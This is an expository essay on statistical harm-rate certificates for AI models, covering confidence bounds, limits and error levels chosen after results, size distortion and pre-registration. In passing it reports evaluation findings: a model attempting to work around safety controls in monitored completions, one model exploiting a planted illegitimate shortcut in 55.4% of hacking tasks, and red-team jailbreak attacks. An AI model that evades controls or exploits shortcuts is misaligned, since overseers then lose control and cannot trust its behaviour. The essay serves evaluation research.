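# E-values and AI harm-rate certificates whose threshold is chosen after the results

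## What a harm-rate certificate says and how such rates are reported now

A harm-rate certificate is a statistical claim about how often an AI model produces harmful output. An evaluator runs the model on test prompts, counts the harmful outputs and, if there are few enough, certifies that the true rate is below some limit, with a stated risk of being wrong. The mathematics is simple and decades old, but it depends on a condition that is easy to break. The evaluator has to decide what to claim, and which counts will support it, before seeing any results.

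If someone chooses part of a certificate's claim after seeing the results, the actual risk of a false certificate may differ from the stated risk. The size of the difference depends on which part they chose late. E-values, a newer measure of statistical evidence, bound the risk for some late choices but not others.

### The test behind a certificate

Suppose an evaluator wants to certify that a model's harm rate is below 1%, and accepts a 5% risk of certifying a model whose harm rate is 1% or higher. The evaluator plans 300 trials. In each trial, a prompt is drawn from a stated source, the model responds, and a grader judges whether the response is harmful. The trials are independent, so the outcome of one does not affect the others.

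The harm rate, θ, is the unknown probability that one trial, drawn and graded in this way, yields a harmful output. The harm limit, p0, is the 1% to be stated in the certificate. The error level, α, is the 5% probability of false certification that the evaluator declares acceptable. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that θ is a property of the whole set-up, not of the model alone. Changing the elicitation method, scoring rule, threat model or sampling changes θ even when the model stays the same.

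The test's null hypothesis is that the model is not safe enough, meaning that its harm rate θ is at or above the limit p0. The evaluator certifies the model by rejecting this hypothesis, so a certification is false if θ ≥ p0. Certifying therefore requires evidence that the model is safe enough, and five prompts that produce no harm are too few to provide it. In a test whose null hypothesis is "no harm", the same five results would count as finding no evidence against the model.

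The evaluator can certify the model only if none of the 300 trials produces a harmful output. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − θ)³⁰⁰, which is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, for a model exactly at the limit and smaller for worse models (0.2% at θ = 2%). This rule therefore keeps the chance of certifying a model at or above the limit below the promised 5%. Allowing even one harmful output would break that promise, because a model at the limit produces at most one in 300 trials 19.8% of the time. Kaur gives 299 as the smallest number of clean trials that suffices at these settings, so the plan has only one more trial than it needs.

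The p-value is the smallest pre-set error level at which the test would have certified the model. A run with no harmful outputs has a p-value of 4.9%, a run with one has 19.8%, and a run with two has 42%. A p-value of 4.9% means that a model exactly at the limit would do at least this well 4.9% of the time. It does not mean that the model has a 4.9% chance of being unsafe. This interpretation requires the evaluator to have settled the rule, including the error level, before seeing the results.

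Evaluators often report the same information as an upper confidence bound, a number computed from the data that exceeds the true harm rate with probability at least 1 − α. At an error level of α = 5%, 300 outputs with none harmful give a bound of 0.99%, and one harmful output among the 300 raises it to 1.57%. Certifying whenever the bound is no higher than the limit amounts to the same test.

The 5% covers only false certificates. Good models often fail too. A model with a true harm rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a harmful output, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. The power of the test is the chance that a model whose harm rate is below the limit passes. Low power is the usual reason an evaluator gets one harmful output, quite possibly from an acceptable model, and wonders whether the plan was too strict.

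### What an evaluator can settle late

At that point an evaluator can revise several parts of the plan. The table shows what each revision might look like for the evaluator in the example.

| Choice | The plan | What the evaluator might do after the results |
|---|---|---|
| Harm limit | 1% | One output is harmful. The evaluator certifies "below 2%" instead. |
| Error level | 5% | One output is harmful. The evaluator certifies "below 1%" at an error level of 20%. |
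| Number of trials | 300 | One output is harmful. The evaluator runs 200 more trials, all clean, and reports one in 500. |
| Severity cutoff | A grader's score of 6 out of 10 or higher counts as harmful | The one harmful output scored 6. The evaluator raises the cutoff to 7. |
| Categories reported | Ten kinds of harm, 300 trials each | The evaluator publishes certificates for the kinds that came out clean. |
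| Attacks used | A fixed set of prompts | Red-teamers, who are paid to make the model misbehave, drop the attacks that failed and build on those that nearly worked. |

All of these choices are post hoc, meaning that the evaluator makes them after seeing the results and possibly because of them. Many such changes have honest reasons. For example, the customer may only ever have needed a limit of 2%, or the output that scored 6 may turn out to be harmless on a second reading.

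The textbook calculation does not account for these changes. If the evaluator enters the revised limit, error level or number of trials as though it had been planned from the start, the calculation gives p-values of 1.7%, 19.8% and 4.0% respectively, each low enough for the revised certificate. But an error level describes how often the evaluator would certify wrongly if the whole exercise were repeated many times under one rule. If the evaluator changes the rule whenever a run goes badly, the repeated exercise is different, and its rate of false certification has to be recalculated.

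The six revisions also affect the claim in different ways. A new limit or error level changes the claim but not the counts. Extra trials change the counts. A new severity cutoff or set of attacks changes what θ means, so the certificate describes a different quantity from the one the evaluator set out to bound. Selective reporting changes which certificates the reader sees, but not the certificates themselves.

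These differences are easy to miss because people in AI policy use "threshold" for the harm limit, the error level and the grader's cutoff. They also use it for a fourth thing, which is neither a rate nor a score.

### Limits in words, limits in numbers

That fourth thing is the capability threshold. The large developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, and with each model they publish a system card describing the tests they ran. Most of the thresholds used to make decisions in these documents are stated in words. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, a model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the experts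 whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing novel ones. Anthropic treats the model as past CB-1 and short of CB-2, but admits that whether it has reached CB-1 is "difficult to say with full confidence".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) follows the same pattern. Astra is the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, a model at this level can, given suitable tools and access, find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and develop new attacks on them without a human directing each step. A count of harmful outputs cannot by itself establish whether a model has this ability.

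*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines how several companies turn test results into a verdict on such a threshold. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the results inform a decision that also rests on holistic judgement of all the available evidence. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic concedes that it cannot specify in advance exactly which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and it asks for a strong argument for safety instead. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as Samadi describes it, uses capability levels, early-warning evaluations and safety cases. Anthropic's concession seems reasonable in a field where tests become outdated within months, but it means that the procedure has no rule like "certify if and only if zero out of 300", and therefore no error level to protect.

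Samadi's main case comes nearer to a proper test. In the 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness against what it called pre-registered thresholds. It rated voice as low risk, while text "marginally" crossed from low into medium. Readers most want to know when a developer set a threshold if the result only just crosses it. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the less favourable result.

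Some individual tests do have numerical thresholds. Anthropic regards a score as notable if it is above 0.80 on its long virology tasks, or at or above the expert average of 0.221 on a virology test with images. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long tasks and 0.58 on the image test. Anthropic notes that it described these evaluations in earlier system cards, where readers can check whether the thresholds have changed.

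An update to the image test, which Anthropic disclosed, changed Claude Opus 5's score from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. The update didn't change the verdict because every score was far above the 0.221 threshold, but it could have if a score had been close to it.

In a more awkward result from the same card, a variant of Mythos 5.1 without its safeguards took a test of running influence campaigns and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated and measures effects on simulated people. Both objections are sensible, and the range did not change after the result. But Anthropic does not say in its summary when it first raised the objections, so a reader cannot tell whether a reassuringly low score would also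 have counted as inconclusive.

### Harm rates without a limit

System cards that report harm rates usually state no limit alongside them. Anthropic tested how Fable 5.1 responds to single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The harmless response rate was 94.67% (± 0.73%) through the programming interface with no added instructions, and 99.53% (± 0.08%) on the company's own chat site. The corresponding harm rates are about 5.3% and 0.5%. These rates depend on a deliberately strict cutoff. For instance, the graders flagged many responses for containing procedural detail even though they discouraged drug use.

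The table with these figures does not give the number of prompts or an acceptable rate, and its caption does not define the ±. The number of trials is hard to infer from the margins. If they are 95% margins on independent trials, they imply roughly 3,600 trials for Fable 5.1 and roughly 53,000 for Claude Opus 5. The two models may have faced such different numbers of trials, or the margins may reflect something else.

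Elsewhere in the card, the company reports finding attempts by the model to work around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This is worded like a certificate. The 0.01% could be a limit set beforehand, a limit chosen afterward to fit the results, or (most likely) a rounded figure.

Some reports also give exact counts, mainly from outside testers. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attackers, tried 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries on Fable 5.1 and extracted useful information on none of the harmful queries and two of the dual-use ones. One hundred trials are too few to support a 1% limit, even with no successes, because a model with a harm rate of 1% would produce that result 37% of the time. The result would support a 3% limit at the 5% error level, provided that someone had named that limit in advance and that the queries were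 a random sample from the population the certificate described.

OpenAI builds its main safety benchmarks around cases that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. It gives 95% confidence intervals for its fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. These rates are useful for comparing one model with the next. For example, OpenAI puts Astra's refusal rate on its cyber jailbreak tests at 91.5%, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% of tests where Astra did not refuse is not a forecast of how often it will fail to refuse in production.

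OpenAI also qualifies rates of zero. In one test, it planted an illegitimate shortcut near very hard hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut 55.4% of the time and Astra never did, but OpenAI cautions that this does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. The card also includes a dated change log. One entry, six days after publication, records that OpenAI revised the naming and substance of a section on how the model reasons about being graded, and removed a comparison plot. These changes did not involve a harm limit, but an outsider would need a log like this to see whether a limit had changed.

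A developer that only compares models has no limit to change after seeing the results. The problem arises when someone reads a harm rate, or an absence of failures, as a claim that harm is rarer than some tolerable level.

### How much a reader can check

Kaur examined nine public disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to see whether a reader could work out a harm rate. Only one endpoint in the nine had both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate. None included the information on dependence between trials that a reader would need to interpret the rate. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and the documents date from 2023 to May 2025, so it does not settle how well current cards report harm rates. The Gray Swan figures show that exact counts now appear at least occasionally.

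An exact count can still leave the relevant harm rate unknown, as Kaur shows with Anthropic's 2023 card for Claude 2. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts, a rate of 1.2% with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But four is the number of prompts, and Anthropic had sampled five responses to each, 1,640 in all. In one of the four cases, only about half of the sampled responses were judged more harmful. Because users receive responses, the rate per response is probably the one that matters once the model is in use, but it can't be recovered from the card.

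A second weakness is small sample size. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability as a one-sided test of whether k successes in n independent trials justify concluding that the true rate is below p0. The paper also gives a sequential version that needs fewer trials on average. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied the test to published data and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered at the limits the accompanying policy claims implied.

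For example, an evaluator might report after 50 clean trials that the capability did not appear. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% would produce that result 60% of the time, so at a 5% error level no outcome of those 50 trials could have supported a 1% limit. The word "implied" in the finding points to another problem. If analysts have to reconstruct the limit from the policy language around an evaluation, the evaluators did not attach a usable limit to the test, and readers cannot tell whether they set one before seeing the results.

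The gaps extend well beyond safety testing. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported the result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. A report that omits the sampling settings is unlikely to include the date on which the evaluator chose the limit.

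None of the disclosures discussed here documents a developer changing a harm limit after seeing a count. The lack of information about timing is not evidence that any developer did so, but readers can rarely check from the disclosures whether one did.

### Writing the limit down first

The obvious remedy is pre-registration, which clinical researchers have long used. They deposit a dated statement of the plan before the results exist. At least one developer, OpenAI, has pre-registered hypotheses about rates of model misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. One of their three pre-registered hypotheses has nearly the form of a harm-rate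 certificate: no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in ChatGPT traffic at or above about 0.003%, or three in 100,000. Certifying a limit that low by the method of the 300-trial example would take about 100,000 clean trials. As its name suggests, their "detectable-incidence threshold" is the lowest rate the audit could detect, which may or may not be a rate that anyone would tolerate.

Williams and colleagues first hypothesised that the simulation would beat the naive forecast that each misbehaviour stays at the previous model's rate. They report plainly that the results did not support this (p = 0.66). Their second hypothesis, that the simulation would beat forecasts based on deliberately hard prompts, was supported (p = 0.047). If they had chosen that comparison after seeing the results, readers would have good reason to dismiss a p-value so close to 0.05.

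They also disclose that the frozen predictions included a change they made to the pipeline after the model's release. By their account, they still fixed the predictions before inspecting the held-out production measurements, as the commitment requires.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluations that feed back into later rounds of testing, contains a limit in the strict form. It freezes the requirement that the exact one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of false admissions be at most 0.20. This limit is lenient, since fourteen trials with no false admissions would satisfy it, and the paper presents it as a working tolerance for one experiment, not a universal standard. More usefully, the protocol gives safety its own verdict, separate from the verdicts on the scientific hypotheses, so a disappointing result elsewhere cannot become a reason to change the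 safety denominator.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) says pre-registration is essential for studies of how much a model helps people do harm, because such studies can influence decisions about release. The paper also warns against treating "no significant difference" as a finding of safety. It calls for equivalence tests, in which researchers must show that the effect lies within bounds they specified beforehand. The null hypothesis θ ≥ p0 reverses the burden of proof in the same way.

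Kaur proposes that laboratories register their harm categories, target rates, sampling and decision criteria before they decide on deployment. This deadline is too late to ensure that laboratories set their criteria before seeing the results. A laboratory could see its counts in March, register its criteria in April, decide on deployment in May and still comply. Kaur's reporting template requires a prespecified minimum detectable effect, but it has no entry for when the laboratory set it.

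Reuel and colleagues include pre-registration in their reporting framework but leave commitments made before a run to separate registries, because they think their platform should ask only for information likely to appear in published documents. The choice is understandable, but it means that the record most readers will consult doesn't show when the limit was set.

A developer who wants to keep the limit private until release can easily publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short fingerprint that any later edit would change, and have an outside service date it. Common minimum thresholds would go further, since a developer cannot quietly adjust a threshold set by someone else. A dated plan still proves only the order of events, so it does not stop an evaluator from trying the model informally, seeing roughly how it behaves and then registering a limit that it will meet.

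Pre-commitment also has a drawback when everyone is honest. An evaluator who committed to a 1% limit and then saw one harmful output in 300 trials gets no certificate, because the upper confidence bound is 1.57%. The data would have supported a limit of 2%, but the evaluator can't certify that limit because they did not commit to it in advance.

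## Choosing the harm limit after the results, with the error level fixed

The evaluator who saw one harmful output in 300 trials can receive a 2% certificate without breaking the 5% promise. As long as the error level stays at 5%, the evaluator can change the harm limit after seeing the count, and the risk of a false certificate is still at most 5%. This requires only a kind of upper confidence bound that statisticians have used since the 1930s, not e-values.

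### The exact bound

Suppose the evaluator tests every possible limit, each at the 5% error level. The run passes at a limit p0 if a model with a harm rate of exactly p0 would produce this few harmful outputs or fewer at most 5% of the time. A count this low is less likely at higher limits, so the run passes at every limit above a certain number, the upper confidence bound U, and fails at every limit below it. Statisticians call this test inversion because it works back from the count to the limits that the count supports.

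With k harmful outputs in n trials, U is the solution of

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α

The left side is the probability that a model with harm rate U produces k or fewer harmful outputs. If the run has no harmful outputs, only the first term remains, so (1 − U)ⁿ = α and U = 1 − α^(1/n). For 300 trials at the 5% level, this gives the 0.99% stated earlier. With one harmful output there is no such simple formula, and we have to solve the equation numerically to get the 1.57%.

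This is the Clopper-Pearson bound. In *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, Clopper and Pearson (1934) gave charts for finding limits that would contain an unknown proportion in a specified percentage of repeated samples. These limits always came from the data, so in that sense the practice of choosing the number after the results predates most of the rules against it.

When no harm occurs in n trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the harm rate at about 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths, and gave it for n above 30. Kaur applies the exact version to AI test suites, where no harmful outputs in 520 prompts gives a bound of 0.57%, and none in 2,100 gives 0.14%.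 Kaur advises laboratories to publish this bound instead of only saying that they observed no harm, since it takes no extra effort and can be calculated for any number of trials.

Readers have to check whether a published bound is one-sided. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses Clopper-Pearson intervals for the probability that a model responds harmfully to one fixed prompt. These intervals are two-sided, with half of the error assigned to each end, so the upper bound after a clean run is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), or 1.22% for 300 trials at α = 5%. Under this formula, the clean run that passes the one-sided test would fail the 1% limit.

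The bound is also cautious. Harmful outputs come in whole numbers, so U can take only certain values, and it is too low less often than α allows. If the true rate is 1.5%, U from 300 trials is at or below that rate only 1.1% of the time. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes a trade-off in which some regulators require exact intervals because their coverage never falls below the stated level, but this guarantee makes the intervals more cautious. The extra caution seems worthwhile for a certificate, since its purpose is to keep a promise about error.

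### Why a late limit is safe

U is at or below the true harm rate θ only if the run passed the test whose limit is exactly θ. Nobody knows which test that is, but its limit does not depend on the data, and the model sits exactly at that limit. The run therefore passes it with probability at most α, and so P(θ ≥ U) ≤ α. The rest of the proof takes two lines:

1. A certificate that the harm rate is below p0 is false only if θ ≥ p0. If p0 ≥ U, then θ ≥ U as well.
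2. The probability that θ ≥ U is at most α, so the probability of a false certificate is at most α.

Neither line depends on how p0 was chosen. The evaluator may have chosen it because a customer asked for it, because it is a round number or because it was the lowest limit the data supported. Two customers can pick different limits from the same run, and both certificates will be true with probability at least 95%.

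Testing many limits here doesn't add to the risk of error the way running many tests normally does. The claims are nested, since a harm rate below 1% is also below 2%. Suppose the true rate is 1.3%. Certificates for 2% and 5% would both be true. A false certificate must have a limit of 1.3% or less, and a run that supports any of those limits also passes the test at 1.3%. The chance of issuing a false certificate is therefore no higher than the chance of passing that one test, however many limits the evaluator considers.

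The argument holds only if the evaluator chooses a limit at or above U. Rounding 1.57% down to 1.5% breaks the guarantee, because a model with a true rate of 1.5% produces at most one harmful output in 300 trials 6.0% of the time. The rest of the plan must also stay fixed, including the number of trials and the severity cutoff.

Some AI safety methods already let users choose the limit after seeing the results, whether or not their designers intended it. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, look for instructions that turn a general language model into a filter against malicious requests. They certify an instruction if the Clopper-Pearson bound on its missed-attack rate is no higher than a limit set by the user. In the simpler of their two procedures, the bounds don't depend on the limit, so a user who changed it afterwards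 would keep the guarantee on missed attacks. This procedure does have to divide the error level among the candidate instructions, because picking the best candidate is another choice made after seeing the results.

### Limits set just above the observed rate

Many people who choose the limit after seeing the results would base it on the observed rate instead of the bound. For example, after 2 harmful outputs in 300 trials, an observed rate of 0.67%, they would certify that the harm rate is "below 1%". The table shows what happens when the model's true rate is exactly 1%, which makes every such certificate false.

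| Harmful outputs in 300 trials | How often this happens | Observed rate | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 0% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 0.33% | 1.57% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 0.67% | 2.08% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 1.00% | 2.56% |
| 4 or more | 35.3% | 1.33% or more | above 3% |

The observed rate is below 1% in the first three rows, which make up 42% of runs. An evaluator who certifies "below 1%" in all of them has a size distortion of more than 8, meaning the actual probability of false certification is more than eight times the declared 5%. An evaluator who never certifies a limit below U issues a false certificate only after a clean run, 4.9% of the time.

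The mistake can be worse when a run has no harmful outputs. The observed rate is then zero, so a limit "just above" it could be 0.01%. A model with a true rate of 0.02%, twice that limit, produces no harmful outputs in 300 trials 94% of the time.

Both evaluators chose their limits after seeing the counts. The one who used the observed rate made the mistake of leaving no allowance for luck. U includes that allowance, so with two harmful outputs it is more than three times the observed rate.

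### Reporting the bound in place of a verdict

If any limit at or above U is safe, the evaluator could report U and let readers apply their own limits. Koobs and Koning (2026) propose this for equivalence tests in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*. In these tests, researchers normally fix a margin, the largest effect they would call negligible. The one-sided version has the same form as a harm-rate certificate, with the margin corresponding to the harm limit.

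People can rarely justify the margin they fix. Koobs and Koning propose replacing the test with a data-dependent margin, a number computed from the results that exceeds the true effect with probability at least 1 − α. For counts of harmful outputs, U is such a number. They trace the idea to work by Westlake in the 1970s. They say other statisticians later recast the problem as a test at a fixed margin, and drug regulators adopted that approach.

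Their main argument concerns what a decision maker can do with each kind of report. Suppose that every possible decision carries a loss that never decreases as the harm rate rises. Then, with probability at least 1 − α, the true loss from a decision is no greater than its loss at a harm rate of U. This holds because the true loss can exceed the loss at U only if the true harm rate is above U, which happens with probability at most α. The guarantee covers every decision, including one made after seeing the data.

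Suppose one harmful output in 300 trials gives U = 1.57%. If the operator opens the model to 10,000 requests a day of the same kind as the test prompts, the bound on the expected number of harmful outputs is 157 a day. If that is too many, the operator can cap requests at 2,000 a day, which lowers the bound to about 31. The same 95% assurance covers both bounds, however many caps the operator compares. If the evaluator had tested only the 1% limit, the test would have failed, and the operator would have learned only that the evaluator could not certify 1%.

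Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, had studied recommendations that come with a high-probability bound on their loss. They show that for any such recommendation, there is one at least as good that treats a confidence set as the full list of plausible values and minimises the worst loss within it. That is the most cautious decision the data allow. Koobs and Koning extend the bound to all other decisions, which is useful because an operator may have commercial or legal reasons to choose one of them.

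### Objections from drug trials

The longest argument about limits chosen after the results took place in medicine. A noninferiority trial tests whether a new drug is no worse than an existing one by more than a margin, and a superiority trial tests whether it is better. A drug that is better also meets the noninferiority limit, just as a harm rate below 1% is also below 2%. Morikawa and Yoshida (1995) showed that a trial can test both claims without adjusting the error level.

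In *Issues of simultaneous tests for noninferiority and superiority*, Ng (2003) accepted the mathematics and noted that it applies to any number of nested hypotheses. Ng objected that testing many of them resembles specifying the hypothesis after the results, which may suit exploratory research but not a confirmatory trial. If researchers always claim the tightest margin their data support, the chance that an identical second trial supports the same claim falls towards one half as the number of margins grows.

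Harm-rate certificates have nearly the same problem. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 trials on a model with a true harm rate of 1% and certifies exactly U, the upper bound from that run. A second run of 300 trials supports that limit only if it has no more harmful outputs than the first, which happens 58% of the time. The figure is above one half only because the two counts can tie. A higher bound from the second run does not show that the first certificate was false, because two equally good estimates will often differ by chance. Anyone who wants a claim that will usually replicate can choose a limit well above U.

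Ng later put the concern differently in a paper with Yuan and Tong, *Conditional Type I Error Rate for Superiority Test* (2011). A sponsor who could test only one claim, and expected the new drug to be about as good as the old one, would test for noninferiority. If the sponsor can also test for superiority without a statistical penalty, it will do so and sometimes succeed by chance. Each trial keeps its error rate, but the field accumulates more false claims of superiority. The paper proposes a stricter level for the superiority test, 0.020 instead of 0.025 in its worked example.

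This drawback carries over to AI. A developer who expects a harm rate of about 1% would sensibly plan to certify 2%, and with a fixed limit could never falsely certify anything lower. With a late limit, the same developer gets a clean run 4.9% of the time and can then announce "below 1%". A reader who collects only the most impressive certificates will find too many that came from such lucky runs. Koyama and Westfall compared the expected losses of the two policies and found that testing both claims generally did better than choosing one, as Ng advised. The exception was when the two treatments were very likely to be equivalent, in which case most claims of superiority would be luck.

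In *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, Campbell and Gustafson (2018) raise a more basic objection. They consider a "pathological" researcher who always sets the margin just above the confidence bound. This researcher claims equivalence every time, so when the effect exceeds the margin, the probability of wrongly claiming equivalence is 100%. They call this conditional probability the pseudo-type I error, and in their simulations it grows as the margin follows the data more closely.

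The calculation is correct, but its 100% is the share of false limits that the evaluator certifies, while the error level is meant to control the share of all runs that end in a false certificate. For a model with a true rate of 1%, an evaluator who always certifies just above U issues a false certificate only after a clean run, which happens 4.9% of the time.

The objection does show that such a certificate is no achievement in itself. A model that produces 60 harmful outputs in 300 trials can also get one, for a limit of 25%. Readers who think of a certificate as a mark of passing may not look at the limit.

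Koobs and Koning do not dispute the 100% figure. They reply that error control for a hypothesis chosen from the data is irrelevant, and that people should compare procedures by what they guarantee to decision makers. This will not persuade anyone who thinks a confirmatory trial should be able to refute a stated claim. The distinction between the two percentages seems to me the better answer, because it answers the objection without rejecting its premises.

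### When the limit should stay fixed

Some decisions depend on a single harm limit. Suppose a law forbids the use of a model with a harm rate of 1% or more. Under that law, rates of 0.2% and 0.9% are equally good, and rates of 1.1% and 20% are equally bad. Koobs and Koning show that when losses have this shape, their bound depends on the data only through the result of the test at that limit, so the decision maker needs only that fixed test. If an evaluator certifies a limit of 2% instead, the claim may be sound, but it does not settle whether anyone may use the model.

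Drug regulators have worked with such limits for decades. Campbell and Gustafson quote European advice on trials that test whether two versions of a drug reach the bloodstream to the same extent. By convention, the ratio between the two amounts must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. If the confidence interval runs from 0.90 to 1.15, the advice allows the researchers to claim the narrower range. If it runs from 0.75 to 1.20, they may not widen the margins to 25% either way to accommodate it. Both claims about the drug would carry the same confidence, but the second is unacceptable because it meets only a more lenient standard than the regulator's.

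Two American cases in the same paper show that who chooses the margin may matter much more than when they choose it. The makers of ximelagatran, a drug to prevent strokes, fixed a margin of two percentage points in advance and met it in two large trials. Advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found the margin too generous, and the agency, which also had concerns about liver damage, refused approval. In a trial of the inhaled insulin Afrezza, the company had set no noninferiority margin. An FDA reviewer applied the usual margin for insulins, 0.4 percentage points on a measure of blood sugar, and accepted the claim because the upper confidence bound was 0.3. Campbell and Gustafson conclude that a margin can be set after the data are collected, as long as it doesn't depend on them, and they would prefer an outside party to set it.

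Koobs and Koning go further and recommend that regulators stop asking for a test at a fixed margin unless their losses depend on whether the harm rate crosses that margin. They suspect that this is rare, since people would not struggle so much to choose a margin if their losses jumped at an obvious point. But a regulator may want a fixed number for other reasons, such as treating every applicant alike or avoiding an argument over each result. Reporting U serves that regulator equally well, because a regulator with a 1% limit can check whether U is at or below 1%, and others can use the same report with their own limits.

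### More than one error level

The proof fails if the evaluator also chooses the error level after seeing the results. After one harmful output in 300 trials, U is 1.57% at the 5% level but just under 1% at the 20% level. An evaluator who wants to certify 1% can do so by switching to the 20% level, but would have stayed at 5% if there had been no harmful outputs.

Each bound is valid for an evaluator who fixed its error level beforehand. If the evaluator switches error levels, the event θ ≥ U no longer refers to a single U, so the second line of the proof does not apply. If the model's true rate is 1%, this evaluator certifies "below 1%" after zero or one harmful outputs, so 19.8% of runs end in a false certificate, although the plan's stated error level was 5%.

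Campbell and Gustafson treat choosing the margin after the results as equivalent to choosing the error level after the results, because for any given data each choice of one corresponds to a choice of the other. This equivalence holds for the chance of replication, which they were discussing, but not for the risk of false certification. Choosing the limit after the results at a fixed error level α keeps that risk at or below α. But if the limit is fixed and the evaluator always raises the error level until the run passes, a model at the limit gets a false certificate every time. Koobs and Koning therefore warn against computing ordinary bounds at many error levels and picking an attractive one, and they use e-values to build a set of bounds that allows such a choice.

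## Choosing the error level after the results

The evaluator who switches from 5% to 20% after one harmful output falsely certifies a model whose harm rate is exactly at the 1% limit in 19.8% of runs: 4.9% at the 5% level and 14.9% at the 20% level. The total is well above 5% and just below 20%, so we can't tell from it whether the evaluator has kept to the declared risk. We need a measure of error that still works when the level varies from run to run.

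### Size distortion

Size distortion is the actual probability of a false certificate (the "size" of the test) divided by the declared error level. Koning (2025), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, prefers this ratio to the difference between the two. A test with a declared level of 1% and an actual error of 2% has a distortion of 2, while one with a declared level of 10% and an actual error of 11% has a distortion of 1.1. The difference is one percentage point in both cases, but most people would find the first much worse.

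If the analyst picks the level based on the data, we must calculate the ratio separately for each level, counting only the runs in which the analyst picked it. In Koning's example, an analyst declares a level of 1% if p ≤ 0.01 and 5% otherwise. The null hypothesis is true, and the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

- The analyst declares 1% only when p is at or below 0.01, so every one of these runs ends in a false rejection. The actual error is 100%, and the distortion is 100.
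- The analyst declares 5% in the other 99% of runs and rejects when p is between 0.01 and 0.05. This happens in 4 of every 99 such runs, so the distortion is about 0.81.

The average distortion is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.81, or 1.8. A quicker way to get this number is to divide the share of all runs that end in a false rejection at each level by that level, then add the results, which gives 1%/1% + 4%/5% = 1.8. For the evaluator who switches between 5% and 20%, the sum is 4.9%/5% + 14.9%/20% = 1.72.

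Koning's analyst rejects only when p ≤ 0.05, which happens 5% of the time, as it would with a fixed 5% level. The distortion doesn't affect someone who ignores the declared level, but it matters to people who would act more boldly on a rejection at 1% than on one at 5%.

### Certifying at level p

An evaluator who wants the strongest possible claim will report the p-value itself as the error level. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2026) describes an epidemiologist who does this, rejecting at 1% if p = 0.01 and at 5% if p = 0.05. If she would do this for any p-value up to 0.10, her true type I error rate is 10%, whatever level she reports.

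If the evaluator always certifies at level p, every run ends in a certificate with a distortion of 1/p. For a continuous p-value, the average of 1/p is infinite, because p-values between 0.1 and 1 contribute 2.3 to the average, those between 0.01 and 0.1 contribute another 2.3, and so does each further tenfold smaller range.

For counts of harmful outputs, the average is finite because no result can have a lower p-value than a run with no harmful outputs. The table shows the calculation for 300 trials of a model whose harm rate is exactly at the 1% limit.

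| Harmful outputs | How often this happens | P-value, declared as the level | Contribution to average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 14.9% | 19.8% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 22.4% | 42.2% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 22.5% | 64.7% | 0.35 |
| 4 | 16.9% | 81.6% | 0.21 |
| 5 or more | 18.4% | 92% or more | 0.19 |

The contributions add up to 3.03. Nobody would publish a certificate at the 65% level, but the first two rows alone give an evaluator who stops at 20% an average distortion of 1.75. More testing increases the distortion because it makes very low p-values possible. With 1,000 trials at the same limit, the average is 6.9.

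### When a late error level is safe

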